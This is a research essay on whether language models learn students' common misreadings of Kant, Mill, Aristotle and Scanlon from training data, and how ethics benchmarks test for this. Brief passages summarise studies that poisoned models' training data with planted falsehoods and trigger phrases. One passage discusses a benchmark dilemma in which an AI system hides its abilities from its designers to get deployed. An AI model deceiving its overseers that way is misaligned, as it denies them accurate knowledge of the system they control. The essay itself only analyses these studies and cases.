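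The misreading of Kant as an argument about consequences seems closer to Krestnikov's false rule than to the random errors, because a student can apply it to lying, theft or breaking promises by asking what would happen to society if everyone did the same. But one false rule, which changed only the first multiplication in a solution and left the remaining steps correct, did worse than the correct answers. The 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solutions 55.6 percent. The Sacramento essay arguably looks more like this exception, since it gets most steps right and one wrong. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for the exception, so the comparison could support either conclusion.

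### Popular falsehoods and planted ones

The best-known evidence from outside the laboratory that models learn shared errors comes from *TruthfulQA*, for which Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions that some people answer falsely because of a common misconception. They call a model's false answer an imitative falsehood if the model's training text makes it likely. When they asked GPT-3 models of different sizes what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck.

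The best model gave truthful answers to 58 percent of the questions, and a human participant to 94 percent. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones, as one would expect if better learners also learn misconceptions better. In one family of models, the largest was 17 percent less truthful than one a sixtieth its size. Part of the small models' advantage came from uninformative answers, which the test counts as truthful. But larger models also did worse when they only had to choose between given answers. They did better than smaller models on similar questions that didn't involve misconceptions.

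Lin and colleagues had filtered over half the test to remove questions that GPT-3 consistently got right, which lowered its score. The models are also very old. *ConflictScore* (2026) reports a TruthfulQA score of 85.03 for gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, when it used retrieved documents to revise its answers. That score isn't directly comparable with the 2021 result, and newer models may have seen the published questions in training. Still, it suggests that a model can avoid many popular falsehoods that its training data probably contains. Post-training, which the 2021 base models lacked, may account for part of the improvement.

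Researchers can also plant falsehoods and vary how often they appear. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on documents that asserted 40 false facts. The model's belief rate was 8 percent with one document per fact, 28 percent with 100, and only 32 percent with 500. If student errors followed the same pattern, a misreading of Kant in 50,000 essays might have little more effect than one in 10,000, though competing accounts could change this.

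A very small share of false text can change a model's output when the text is about a narrow subject. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, Alber and colleagues made medical misinformation 0.001 percent of a model's training data. Harmful completions rose by 4.8 percent on prompts designed to provoke them, while scores on standard language benchmarks did not change.

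The middle estimate for flawed Kant pages in *Essential-Web* was one in 800,000, an eighth of the share that Alber and colleagues planted. The highest estimate was 15 times their share. The planted share therefore falls between the two estimates, but the content differs. Alber and colleagues simulated an attacker who chooses false claims to change a model's answers. Students have no such aim, and their essays mix the error with a good deal of accurate material.

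It may also be wrong to compare shares at all. Krestnikov cites 2025 work by Souly and colleagues, who found that the number of documents needed to poison a model stays nearly constant as models grow. But they mostly planted responses to rare trigger phrases, which other text doesn't contradict, whereas accurate pages on the same argument do contradict a misreading of Kant.

### Recognizing a reliable source

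The calculations so far assume that the model can't tell good accounts from bad ones. But a journal article and a homework answer differ in many ways, and a model can use those differences because it predicts each token from all the text before it.

Suppose 90 percent of the text on the lying promise is coursework, which gives the wrong reason 70 percent of the time. The other 10 percent is scholarship, which gives it 5 percent of the time. These numbers are purely illustrative. The overall error share is

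0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.635,

or 63.5 percent. A model that ignored the setting would learn this figure, and under greedy decoding it would always give the wrong reason. A model that recognizes a scholarly setting should err only about 5 percent of the time there, and greedy decoding would give the right reason.

The model doesn't need to be certain that a text is scholarship. If it gives scholarship probability *w*, it gives the wrong reason probability 0.70 − 0.65*w*, which falls below one half once *w* exceeds about 31 percent. Since *w* starts at 10 percent, a single cue can raise it past that threshold if the cue is more than four times as common in scholarship as in coursework. A reference to the page numbers of the standard German edition of Kant's works is probably such a cue.

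The wording of a prompt can also make a model's answer less accurate. "Explain why Kant thinks lying promises are wrong" reads like a homework question, so a base model might continue it with a homework answer. The model could explain Kant incorrectly in the style of a student even if it can explain him correctly in the style of a journal, because it has learned both accounts.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, explain why a model might learn to track reliability at all. In their simplest setup, each training text states two facts. With probability ρ, both are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that can tell which kind of text it is reading predicts the second fact better. If there are very many possible false answers, its loss on that fact falls by

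*H*(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ),

which is largest when half the texts are reliable. The Sacramento essay shows how this could work for Kant. It equates the categorical imperative with the Golden Rule as well as misstating the lying promise argument. If students who make the first mistake tend to make the second, a model can lower its loss by treating the Golden Rule as a warning sign, which would make it more likely to continue with the unhappy society.

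Ravfogel and colleagues trained a tiny model on texts that were 99 percent true. It memorized the correct facts within 1,000 training batches but took about 7,500 to start distinguishing true texts from false ones. A model might therefore learn what people say about a topic well before it learns whom to rely on. Ravfogel and colleagues also tested Llama-3-8B, an ordinary pretrained model. The probability it assigned to the correct answer was about 4.5 times lower when a factual statement followed two false sentences than when it followed two true ones.

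Their evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is weaker. They used news articles in which annotators had marked some events as certainly not factual, and found two such events in the same article about twice as often as chance would predict. But these labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so an accurate report that a meeting did not take place would count toward the total.

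In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested whether a source's reliability affects how much a model later learns from it. They gave famous people random aliases and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on statements about which alias belonged to whom, together with questions and answers about the aliases. One random string marked statements that agreed with the answers, and another marked statements that didn't. In a second round of training, the model saw new statements with the same two markers but no questions. It made more use of the statements with the marker that had earlier signaled agreement with the answers.

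The effect was small but stronger in larger models. The model also partly absorbed the unreliable statements in the first round, even though they conflicted with the answers it was training on. A model that has learned to discount student essays may still pick up something from them.

Most pretraining text doesn't come with a marker of its source, but developers can add one. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each page's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of its text for the first 90 percent of training and left it out for the rest. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way reached the same average score on ten tests as an ordinary model trained on 50 percent more text.

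The domain names also affected the finished model's answers. It got 60.9 percent right on a test of common sense when the name of a trivia site came before the questions, and 53.6 percent when 4chan, an anonymous message board, was named instead. Gao and colleagues didn't run any similar test on philosophy, such as whether the model explains Kant better after the address of a philosophy encyclopedia than after that of an essay-sharing site.

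Gao and colleagues then replaced each domain name with a meaningless code, and the average score stayed the same. So the benefit came from showing the model which pages belong together, and didn't depend on information about a site's reputation. They also note that the model may have learned only to organize the text better, without learning which groups are good. Its TruthfulQA score rose from 35.2 to 38.5, but the extra training text alone raised an ordinary model's score to 37.8. The researchers ran each experiment once, so the 0.7-point difference between the two models means little.

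Markers may help most when there is a lot of poor text. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many facts a model could store when seven eighths of its training data was junk. When the junk was random facts, the model learned far fewer of the useful ones unless it was trained for much longer. Putting a special token in front of the useful texts reduced the damage. The junk took up capacity but did not contradict the useful facts, so this experiment concerns knowledge that a model fails to acquire. Bad coursework could similarly leave a model with a vaguer idea of Kant, even if the model never adopts a particular misreading.

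Some cues could lead a model toward the wrong source. *Formality Is Favored*, a 2024 paper cited by Krestnikov, found that models trained on conflicting claims tend to follow formal, well-written text. This tendency would favor an encyclopedia over a forum thread, but also a polished essay that misreads Kant over a clumsy post that gets the argument right. Educational filters already favor the polished essay.

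*Whose Facts Win?* (2026) reports that when texts in the prompt conflict, models prefer sources with a better reputation. Repetition also influences them, and the paper proposes extra training to remove this effect. But choosing between two labeled sources in a prompt is easier than weighing thousands of unlabeled ones over months of training.

### What this predicts for ethical theories

One can argue from these experiments that most student errors will have little effect on what models learn. Students who misunderstand Kant make many different errors, while people who understand his argument tend to agree on its main steps. Each error therefore makes up only a small share of the accounts, and models may give random errors even less weight than that share. Models can also learn to recognize scholarly writing. On this view, a model could explain Kant better than nearly all the students whose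 essays it was trained on, much as the chess models outplayed the people whose games they were trained on.

The opposing argument is that many student errors aren't random. The most familiar ones are simple, apply to many cases and come with a stock phrase. "The greatest good for the greatest number" and "moderation in everything" are easier to predict than a careful paragraph on Mill or Aristotle. If teachers and study guides repeat these errors, the correct account may be in the minority even outside coursework. With greedy decoding, a model would then repeat the common mistake every time.

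The two arguments lead to different predictions about a model's answers:

| Condition | If errors wash out | If the model absorbs a shared error |
|---|---|---|
| The same question many times, in different words | Occasional mistakes that differ | The same mistake again and again |
| Lower temperature | Fewer mistakes | More mistakes |
| A larger base model | Fewer mistakes | As many or more, unless it gets better at recognizing reliable text |
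| A scholarly setting | Little change | Fewer mistakes, if scholars avoid the error |

A model might reliably explain a part of Kant that students misunderstand in many ways and still repeat the consequence misreading. One guess is that models are unlikely to learn slips such as attributing an example to the wrong book, and most likely to learn the consequence misreading, the omission of "merely" from the humanity formula, the confusion of utilitarianism with majority rule, and the reading of Aristotle's mean as an average amount.

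Besides models that average out errors, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes models that rely on different sources for different skills, and models that generalize beyond what any single source can do. A model might learn the lying promise example from students, the idea of a contradiction from logic textbooks and the purpose of promises from law. It could then combine them into an argument that few of its sources give in full, so counting how often each answer appears in those sources would not predict the model's answer.

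### From facts to philosophy

Most of these experiments use claims with short, definite answers, such as a sum or a person's occupation, but a misreading of Kant usually lies in how sentences connect. The student and the scholar both write that nobody would believe promises if everyone made false ones. They disagree about why that matters. Much of the student's text therefore supports the correct account as well, and a model could learn the shared steps from student essays and the correct reason from other sources. It could also learn that either reason is acceptable, since the surrounding words are so similar.

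Philosophers also state views they reject. An article may describe the consequence misreading at length before arguing against it, and Mill brings in consequences to criticize Kant. Counting matching phrases would class both as examples of the misreading. A model might learn from them that the misreading is common and wrong if it follows the whole passage, but it might not if it mainly picks up which words occur together. The experiments with planted facts don't settle which is more likely, because their documents present the false claims as true.

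In Krestnikov's corpus, only the correct solutions themselves supported the correct method, but Kant's argument has other support. Many pages, including some bad essays, say that Kant doesn't judge actions by their results, which conflicts with the claim that he forbids lying because of its results. A model that connects the two statements has evidence against the second. But people often explain everyday moral rules by their consequences, so the misreading also fits a great deal of other text. Krestnikov leaves open what happens in fields with competing bodies of knowledge, and ethics is one of them.

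Medical claims are also easier to check than philosophical ones. Alber and colleagues checked a model's statements against databases of established medical relationships, and their method achieved an F1 score of 85.7 percent. There is no comparable database of what Kant's arguments establish. A reader can check claims about what Kant wrote against his texts, but still has to judge whether a paraphrase is faithful.

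Models may also use information about reliability differently when a claim has no agreed answer. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) gives models the track records of fictional informants and asks how much to trust their spiritual or scientific explanations of the same event. The task treats neither explanation as correct, so it measures how far trust carries over from one subject to another. Whether Kant was right about lying is partly a question without an agreed answer, but what reason he gave is not. A model that treated both as matters of opinion might give too little weight to a careful scholar's account of Kant's reason.

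The models in the training experiments are tiny by current standards, and most of them answer immediately from what they have stored. A current model can reason through the lying promise before it answers. It may then work out that the man's plan fails whether or not anyone is unhappy, even if most of the essays it trained on missed this. But it may also reason carefully from the wrong starting point if it first retrieves the claim that Kant worried about the collapse of society.

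## How accurately models state and apply ethical theories

Finding out whether a model shares the Sacramento student's misreading requires asking it why Kant forbids the lying promise. Most tests of models' ethics don't require a reason. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveys 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models. All but one score the model's verdicts, such as whether an action is wrong, but only 33 also require a justification. Thirteen test whether a prompt can steer the model toward a different moral outlook.

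*Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) says that a model that can apply an ethical theory to a question gives both a judgment and a justification that validly derives it from the theory's principles and the morally relevant facts. The Sacramento essay reaches the right judgment, but its justification is wrong. A model could likewise match most people's judgments without ever giving a valid justification.

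### Applying a theory defined in the prompt

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) includes one of the most detailed tests of models on specific ethical theories. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy, nearly two thirds of them with doctorates, wrote rubrics for 1,000 dilemmas. Each rubric lists weighted criteria for grading an answer. A separate set, MoReBench-Theory, has expert-written rubrics for 150 dilemmas, 30 for each of five theories.

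The set covers Kant, Aristotle and Jeremy Bentham's act utilitarianism, which applies the principle of utility directly to each decision. It also covers two theories based on agreement. In T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. In David Gauthier's contractarianism, morality consists of the rules that rational, self-interested people would accept in a bargain.

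Each criterion describes one feature of an answer and has a weight from −3 to 3, with negative weights for features that a good answer avoids. OpenAI's GPT-oss-120b, a language model, acts as the judge and decides for each criterion whether the answer meets it. The score is the share of the total weight that the answer gets right:

score = 100 × Σ|*wᵢ*|*sᵢ* / Σ|*wᵢ*|,

where *wᵢ* is the weight of a criterion, and *sᵢ* is 1 if the answer meets a positive criterion or avoids a negative one, and 0 otherwise.

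Chiu and colleagues tested 14 models from 2025 or earlier, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For their main results, they graded the thinking trace, which is the text a model writes before it answers. They also graded the final answers.

| Theory | Average score, thinking trace | Average score, final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Kantian deontology | 65.9 | 77.4 |
| Act utilitarianism | 64.8 | 76.0 |
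| Contractualism | 62.6 | 73.1 |
| Virtue ethics | 58.0 | 73.5 |
| Contractarianism | 56.7 | 68.8 |

Virtue ethics trails Kant by about 8 points on the traces but only about 4 on the final answers, which are closer to what a user would read. Companies with closed models usually show only a summary of the trace, which can lower the trace score. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 27.9 for virtue ethics on its trace and 74.6 on its final answers. Leaving out the three Gemini models raises every average trace score by 5 to 7 points but doesn't change the order of the two highest and two lowest theories.

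The prompt names the theory and defines it, so a high score shows that a model can follow a definition, but is little evidence of what it would have told a user who simply asked about Kant. The prompt defines Kant's theory as holding that it is immoral to act on a principle that the agent "cannot consistently decide everyone should act on". A model that would otherwise have argued that society would be unhappy if everyone acted on the principle may well drop that argument after reading this definition.

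The rubrics may not catch the misreading either. Chiu and colleagues print a full rubric for one of the general dilemmas, about whether a research expedition should continue toward a Himalayan summit when one climber shows signs of altitude sickness. The rubric's 20 criteria reward an answer for weighing the research against the climber's safety and penalize it for recommending that the team leave the climber behind. None of them concerns an ethical theory, because the experts had instructions to keep the general rubrics neutral between theories. For MoReBench-Theory, the experts wrote criteria to fit the theory's definition, but they had no instructions to penalize common misreadings. The released rubrics would show whether any did so anyway.

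In another dilemma from the general set, an AI system could help more people in crisis if it hid its abilities from its designers, who would otherwise hesitate to deploy it. On the practical reading of Kant, the plan fails as a universal law because designers would stop believing any system's account of its abilities, so hiding them would no longer get a system deployed. A model with the student's misreading would predict the same loss of trust but object that the public would suffer. Both answers would meet the criterion "Considers what would happen if every AI system deceived its designers". Only a criterion about why the loss of trust matters could distinguish them.

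Even if some rubrics had such a criterion, the averages would barely change. The general rubrics average 23 criteria, with an average absolute weight of about 2.25, so one criterion of maximum weight is worth just under 6 points out of 100. If 10 of the 30 Kantian rubrics had one and a model failed all ten, its average Kantian score would fall by about 2 points. Kierans and colleagues have a related complaint, that it's hard to tell from MoReBench scores whether a model misunderstood a norm or misapplied it.

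The judge seems fairly reliable, at least on the general dilemmas. Two experts graded answers to 100 of them, and Chiu and colleagues treated one expert's grades as correct. The judge's F1 score was 76 percent in its worst category, while the other expert's was 73 percent. But checking whether an answer mentions a climber's safety is easier than checking whether it gives Kant's reason, and a judge that shared the student's misreading could accept the wrong reason every time.

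High scores also partly reflect length, because a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. In a check of the general rubrics, trained philosophers wrote answers of about 500 words to 30 dilemmas, and two sets of their best answers averaged 0.53 and 0.55. The models' final answers averaged 72.3, which is much higher if 0.53 corresponds to 53 on the models' scale. The models' answers were also much longer, at about 4,900 characters.

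### Why the models did best on Kant and utilitarianism

Models score highest on two theories that ethics coursework covers heavily. This counts against the idea that student errors have badly damaged models' understanding, since the damage should be greatest where students write the most. Chiu and colleagues suggest that models may do well on these theories because academic literature discusses them often, or because training on human preferences indirectly rewards this kind of reasoning. If the first explanation is right, a large amount of text may help a model even if some of it is wrong.

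But the amount students write about each theory doesn't explain the scores on its own. Introductory courses often teach Aristotle alongside Kant and Mill, yet the thinking traces scored almost as low on virtue ethics as on Gauthier's theory, which students presumably write about far less. The definitions in the prompts also reduce how much a model has to recall, so they could hide both harm and benefit from training on coursework.

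The rubrics for some theories may also be harder than others. An answer can probably meet many utilitarian criteria by listing the effects on everyone involved, while a good contractarian answer has to work out what each side would gain from a bargain and what it would concede. Chiu and colleagues found a significant difference between theories after controlling for differences between models (*F*(4, 52) = 19.71, *p* < 0.001). The 52 fits an analysis of one average per model and theory, since (14 models − 1) × (5 theories − 1) = 52. Such an analysis shows that the models tend to rank the theories in the same order, but not that this order would hold if other experts wrote new rubrics.

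Chiu and colleagues also describe the result as partiality toward the two theories, but partiality would be a separate finding. A student assigned essays on Kant and Gauthier can write the better one on Kant and still agree with Gauthier.

### Reconstructing arguments from an encyclopedia

In *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) test justifications more directly. They used three articles on consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a reference work by scholars. The language model Qwen3.7-Max extracted arguments from the articles and restated them as premises and a conclusion. About two thirds survived a review that removed unfaithful paraphrases and premises that didn't support the conclusion.

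One of the arguments explains how a consequentialist can object to harmless lies. Its premises are that false belief is bad in itself, that causing something bad in itself is wrong unless other reasons outweigh it, and that deception and broken promises cause or attempt to cause false beliefs. The conclusion is that both are wrong even when they cause no pain. The argument differs from Kant's because it appeals to consequences, and from the student's because it doesn't depend on anyone's unhappiness.

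One type of question gives the model the premises and asks for the conclusion, and the other gives the conclusion and asks for the premises. Both types include the original passage, and some versions add the name of the theory, definitions or the whole article. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then compares the answer with the reference argument and computes an F1 score.

Twelve models scored between 0.39 and 0.51, with DeepSeek-R1 lowest and Gemini 2.5 Pro highest. Every model was better at finding premises than conclusions, by about 0.08 on average. Extra context made little difference.

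The scores are low partly because of the scoring method. If a model lists the expected conclusion along with three others, its recall is 1 but its precision is 0.25, so its F1 score is 0.4. If it states "deception is wrong" and "breaking promises is wrong" separately, the judge may match neither to a reference conclusion that combines them and give the model 0, although the two together are exactly right.

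Kierans and colleagues therefore tried other formats on five later models: GPT-5.1, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Telling a model how many premises to list helped most. It raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on premise questions from 0.51 to 0.66, for example. Each model scored between 0.65 and 0.68 with its best format.

Those figures are optimistic because the researchers picked each model's best format after seeing the results. When they gave all five models the same improved instructions, the average rose from 0.51 to 0.58. GPT-5.1 led by about 0.09, mostly because it was better at finding conclusions.

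Kierans and colleagues also removed the original passage from the conclusion questions. This barely lowered any model's score and often raised it. In the version that names the theory, GPT-5.1's score rose from 0.54 to 0.68, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose by between 0.13 and 0.27 depending on the version. They infer that the models had already learned these standard arguments and that the passage can interfere with their answers.

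A simpler explanation, though, is that a model could infer the conclusion from the premises, which were still in the prompt. In the argument from the deontology article, the first premise is that people have a right not to be used merely as a means to good consequences without their consent. The conclusion is that one must never use another person's body, labor or talents in this way. Someone who had never heard of the argument could infer that conclusion from the premise.

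The premise questions would test memory better if they left out the passage. A tester could use the same format for Kant by telling the model that he forbids the lying promise and asking for his premises without providing any text. The model would have to give some reason why universal lying promises are a problem, and a grader could check whether that reason was that the plan would fail or that society would be unhappy.

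Kierans and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their test. It draws on only three articles, and nobody has measured how well human experts would do on it. The judge model's grades agreed only moderately with a human grader's (κ of about 0.52). The researchers chose the judge using answers from just two models, so it may grade other models' phrasing more harshly. The judge was also one of the five models in the second round, so it graded its own answers.

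Some of the reference arguments are questionable too. One concludes that cultivating virtues such as prudence isn't inherently selfish, because these virtues benefit others, but the benefit to others is already one of its premises. Another premise, about the virtuous person's motives, arguably adds little, yet a model that omits it scores lower on recall.

Most importantly, the source is an encyclopedia written by experts. A model may follow a scholar's argument well and still answer a homework question the way students usually do. The test might miss a misreading common among students because the prompt sounds like scholarship.

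### An essay on Scanlon

Philosophers have also given models ordinary essay assignments. Leiter Reports' *How much trouble are we in with the ChatGPT5?* reports that in 2025 the philosopher Jason Bridges asked GPT-5 for a 1,000-word essay on Scanlon. The essay had to argue that contractualism doesn't fully account for how our moral reasons come from other people as particular human beings. Brian Leiter, who runs the blog and is Bridges's colleague, called the result "alarmingly competent".

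The essay states Scanlon's view nearly correctly in its first paragraph. It has a thesis, considers how Scanlon might reply, and presents Emmanuel Levinas and Iris Murdoch as alternatives. An instructor marking it against a general rubric would probably give it a good grade.

By the end of its first section, however, it has replaced Scanlon's test of what nobody could reasonably reject with a requirement that principles "be acceptable to all rational agents". These are different standards. Suppose a factory owner refuses to install cheap safety guards in a town with no other jobs. Workers who look only to their own interests may rationally accept a rule that permits this, since a dangerous job is better than none. They could still reasonably reject the rule, because it exposes them to serious injury to save the owner a small expense.

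Asking whether the workers' rational acceptance makes the rule permissible would therefore expose the confusion, since on Scanlon's view it does not. The essay never considers such a case, so it's unclear whether GPT-5 would get it wrong or was only careless with a word. The essay does use the word in its criticism, objecting that we don't live among "rational agents" in the abstract. But its main complaint, that the theory treats people as types rather than individuals, would make sense with the correct wording too, and its conclusion returns to reasonable rejection.

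This is one essay with no published grade, and Bridges's prompt specified its thesis. It shows that a polished essay from a 2025 model can describe a theory imprecisely, but it is not evidence of how often this happens or of how well models handle Kant's or Mill's theories.

Few other published answers in these studies describe a theory in enough detail for a grader to check its accuracy. Chiu and colleagues print a summary of Gemini 2.5 Pro's thinking about an AI chess tutor that may be making its students too dependent. The summary calls deontology and utilitarianism "under scrutiny" without explaining what either theory implies, so a grader can't tell which version of each the model is using.

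### Simulated philosophers

Knowing ethical theories includes knowing where scholars disagree about them. A model that treats one reading of what Kant means by a contradiction as settled would misinform a student, even if that reading is defensible. In *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, Shi and Haupt (2026) tested whether models can reproduce philosophers' disagreements. They collected the profiles and survey answers of 277 professional philosophers, then gave seven models each philosopher's profile, including specialties and education, and asked how that person would answer 100 philosophical questions.

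The models' answers varied too little. The philosophers' answers to a question had an average variance of 0.062 on a scale from 0 (reject) to 1 (accept), while the models' averages ranged from 0.026 to 0.043. The models also relied too heavily on a philosopher's specialty. In a larger survey of 1,785 philosophers, specialists in ancient philosophy were 26 percentage points more likely than others to favor an Aristotelian account of practical reason. In the models' answers, the difference averaged 69 points. The difference was only 2 points among the 277 philosophers, but fewer than five of them specialized in ancient philosophy, so the larger survey is the better comparison.

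Shi and Haupt ran the models at temperature 0, which makes a model give its most likely answer every time, and this may cause part of the exaggeration. If 60 percent of the specialists and 35 percent of other philosophers accept a view, a model whose probabilities match these figures will answer "accept" for every specialist and "reject" for everyone else. A real difference of 25 points then becomes 100, and all disagreement within each group disappears. Sampling many answers at a higher temperature would show how much of the exaggeration remains, and Shi and Haupt list this as future work.

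Still, a student who asks a chatbot once what scholars of Aristotle think gets only one answer, which may suggest much more agreement than there is. The experiment doesn't test whether the models can explain Aristotle's own view. A model could describe the doctrine of the mean perfectly and still be wrong about how many philosophers accept it.

### Misreadings in the tests

Researchers who test models on ethics also have to define the theories, and their definitions can contain the same errors as student essays. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, write that utilitarianism "is guided by the principle that the ends justify the means". This is partly true as a summary of Mill, and the same section says that utilitarians aim to maximize overall happiness. Together, the two sentences are imprecise but not clearly wrong.

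The section also says, less defensibly, that a utilitarian considers a lie justified if the truth would harm the speaker or someone else. By this description, a utilitarian would allow a builder to lie about an unsafe balcony because admitting the danger could lose the builder a contract. But Mill would also count the harm to people who might fall.

Nokhiz and colleagues also describe the other theories loosely. They define deontology as judging actions by well-established rules, which is close to the idea that duty means obedience, although deontology includes more than Kant's ethics. They define virtue ethics as judging an action by how well it fits the agent's virtues, which, taken literally, would make it hard to criticize someone who has no virtues.

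The study measures consistency rather than accuracy, so these definitions matter less than they otherwise would. For each scenario, the researchers asked three small open models (Mistral 7B, GPT-OSS-20B and Llama 3.1 8B) three related questions from the standpoint of one theory. They translated the answers into formal logic and checked each pair for contradictions. Up to 78 percent of pairs conflicted.

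A consistent model isn't necessarily accurate, however. A model that gave the student's reason, an unhappy society, in all three answers would have no contradictions. A model that gave Kant's real reason twice and the student's once would be more accurate, but could have contradictions in two of the three pairs of answers.

MoReBench defines the theories more carefully, and its definition of Kant's theory correctly forbids treating people as *mere* means. But the definition also says that duties are not grounded "solely" in consequences, which suggests that consequences may be part of the reason. It also lists "our legal duties to follow the law" as one of three categories of Kantian duty. This is defensible, since Kant does think we have duties under law, but a model could use it to argue that government clerks must make lying promises when ordered to.

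The definition of Scanlon's theory contains a slip similar to GPT-5's. It starts with principles that nobody could reasonably reject, but then switches to whether each person could "reasonably accept" the principle. A generous worker might reasonably accept a rule that gives her all the dangerous jobs, but she could just as reasonably reject it, so the rule would pass the acceptance test and still fail Scanlon's. The definition of Aristotle's theory describes the mean as a "balance between extremes" and doesn't mention that the mean depends on the person or that some acts have no mean. It doesn't say that the mean is an average amount, but it doesn't rule out that misreading either.

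The experts worked from the same definitions that appear in the models' prompts, so an error in a definition could affect both the experts' work and the models' answers. A model that follows the flawed definition might then score higher than one that knows the theory better.

Other benchmarks leave out most of the theory. ETHICS, which Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2020, tests utilitarianism by asking a model which situations are more pleasant, deontology by testing its grasp of moral rules, and virtue ethics by asking it to identify character traits. But pleasure, rules and character don't each belong to a single theory. Mill's utilitarianism, for example, also relies on rules and has room for good character. The theories differ mainly over what makes a rule or a trait good.

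A high score on the utilitarian part therefore means that a model can predict how pleasant people find things. Comparing two experiences doesn't require adding up gains and losses across people, so a model that ranks a quiet night above a sleepless one might still wrongly state that a utilitarian must accept the nine-to-one vote for nightly fireworks. Likewise, a model can identify commonly accepted duties without being able to explain why Kant thinks they bind us.

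Kierans and colleagues find a similar problem in Jiao and colleagues' 2025 LLM Ethics Benchmark. The benchmark's definition of moral reasoning includes applying principles, but it scores models with Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account of what people care about, such as harm and fairness. Mill, Kant and Aristotle all care about harm. Answers that show concern for harm therefore don't establish which of their principles a model can apply, or whether it understands any of them.

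### The record for each misreading

The table lists the misreadings discussed earlier, together with the confusion about Scanlon, and the closest evidence from the studies above.

| Misreading | Closest evidence | Result for models |
|---|---|---|
| Kant forbids lying because of its bad results | Chiu and colleagues test Kantian reasoning but supply the definition | No separate result |
| Kant forbids using people as a means at all | Kierans and colleagues include an argument with "merely" in its conclusion | No separate result |
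| Kantian duty means obedience | The definition in MoReBench may encourage it | Not tested |
| The categorical imperative is the Golden Rule | None | Not tested |
| Utilitarianism follows the majority | The definition in MoReBench rules it out | Not tested without the definition |
| For utilitarians, any good end justifies the means | Nokhiz and colleagues use the slogan themselves | Not tested |
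| Aristotle's mean is an average amount | The definition in MoReBench leaves it open | No separate result |
| Relativism implies tolerance | None | Not tested |
| Scanlon requires what rational agents would accept | GPT-5's essay for Bridges | One apparent case, in 2025 |

The only apparent misreading by a model in these studies concerns a theory that students write about less than Kant's or Mill's. But none of the studies reports testing for a common student error and failing to find it, so they don't show that models avoid these errors. Even the newest models covered here, such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, have stronger successors, which may explain the theories better.

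A direct test would take fewer resources than the training experiments. Researchers could ask a model, in 100 different wordings, to explain the lying promise, then ask the diagnostic question about the town that is happier without credit. Two people who know Kant's text would record the reason each answer gives, without knowing which model wrote it. If a model made the student's mistake in 5 percent of its answers, and the answers were independent, the mistake would have a 99.4 percent chance of appearing at least once in 100 answers. If it never appeared, the true rate would probably be below 3 percent.

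Half of the prompts could include an accurate definition of Kant's theory. A model that made the mistake only without the definition would have trouble recalling the theory. If it still blamed the unhappy society when given the definition, it would have trouble applying the theory, and a better encyclopedia entry in its training data might not help.

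## Whether theoretical errors change moral judgments

A model with the Sacramento student's misreading of Kant may still give good advice. Most people who ask a chatbot what to do never mention Kant. The misreading changes the advice only if the model actually bases its advice on Kant's theory, a correct reading would lead to different advice in that case, and nothing else in the model's training already determines the answer.

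### A false deadline

Suppose a company tells a model to act as a Kantian. An office manager there needs a short form from every employee by Monday, and she knows some people are always three days late. She asks the model to write that the forms are due on Friday. Nobody is worse off for filling in the form early, so the lie is about as harmless as a lie can be.

A model that correctly interprets Kant tests the manager's maxim, "To get things on time, I will announce a deadline earlier than the real one." If everyone did this, employees would take "Friday" to mean Monday, and the latecomers would be late again. The false deadline would no longer get the manager her forms on time. On Korsgaard's practical reading, this is a contradiction, so the model declines to write the announcement. The humanity formula also counts against the lie, because employees can't agree to a deception they don't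 know about.

A model that repeats the student's misreading judges the message by whether people would be worse off if everyone announced false deadlines. They probably wouldn't be much worse off, since employees would add a few days to every date and offices would run about as they do now. The model therefore writes the message. It might instead predict widespread confusion and refuse, but then its answer depends on a guess about office life that Kant's argument doesn't require.

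The misreading can also make a model too strict. If a user asks whether she may stay childless to have more time for her research, the model may object that humanity would die out if everyone did so. But everyone would still get the extra time, so there is no contradiction on the practical reading. It is harder to say whether she could *will* such a world.

In ordinary cases, the two models would agree on the verdict and differ only in their reasons. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) compares the reasons that people and models choose for their moral judgments. In cases about duties, human annotators most often chose "irrelevant" (37.9 percent), typically because an excuse had no bearing on the duty. Leading models most often chose "morally wrong" (57.0 percent), and open models did so almost as often. If a babysitter says she doesn't have to come because she has just painted her kitchen,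 either label would mean that she is in the wrong, but only "irrelevant" identifies what is wrong with her excuse. The labels are coarse, though, and a model that picks "morally wrong" may also be able to identify the painting as irrelevant.

### What post-training changes

Post-training can make a model refuse to write the false deadline without teaching it anything about Kant. The training data might include an example answer that declines the manager's request and offers an honest reminder instead. A rater might prefer that answer to one that contains the lie, or a developer might write a principle against helping users deceive people. Each of these makes refusal more likely without any reference to a contradiction in the manager's maxim. The model could still wrongly tell a philosophy student that Kant objected to lying because it makes society unhappy.

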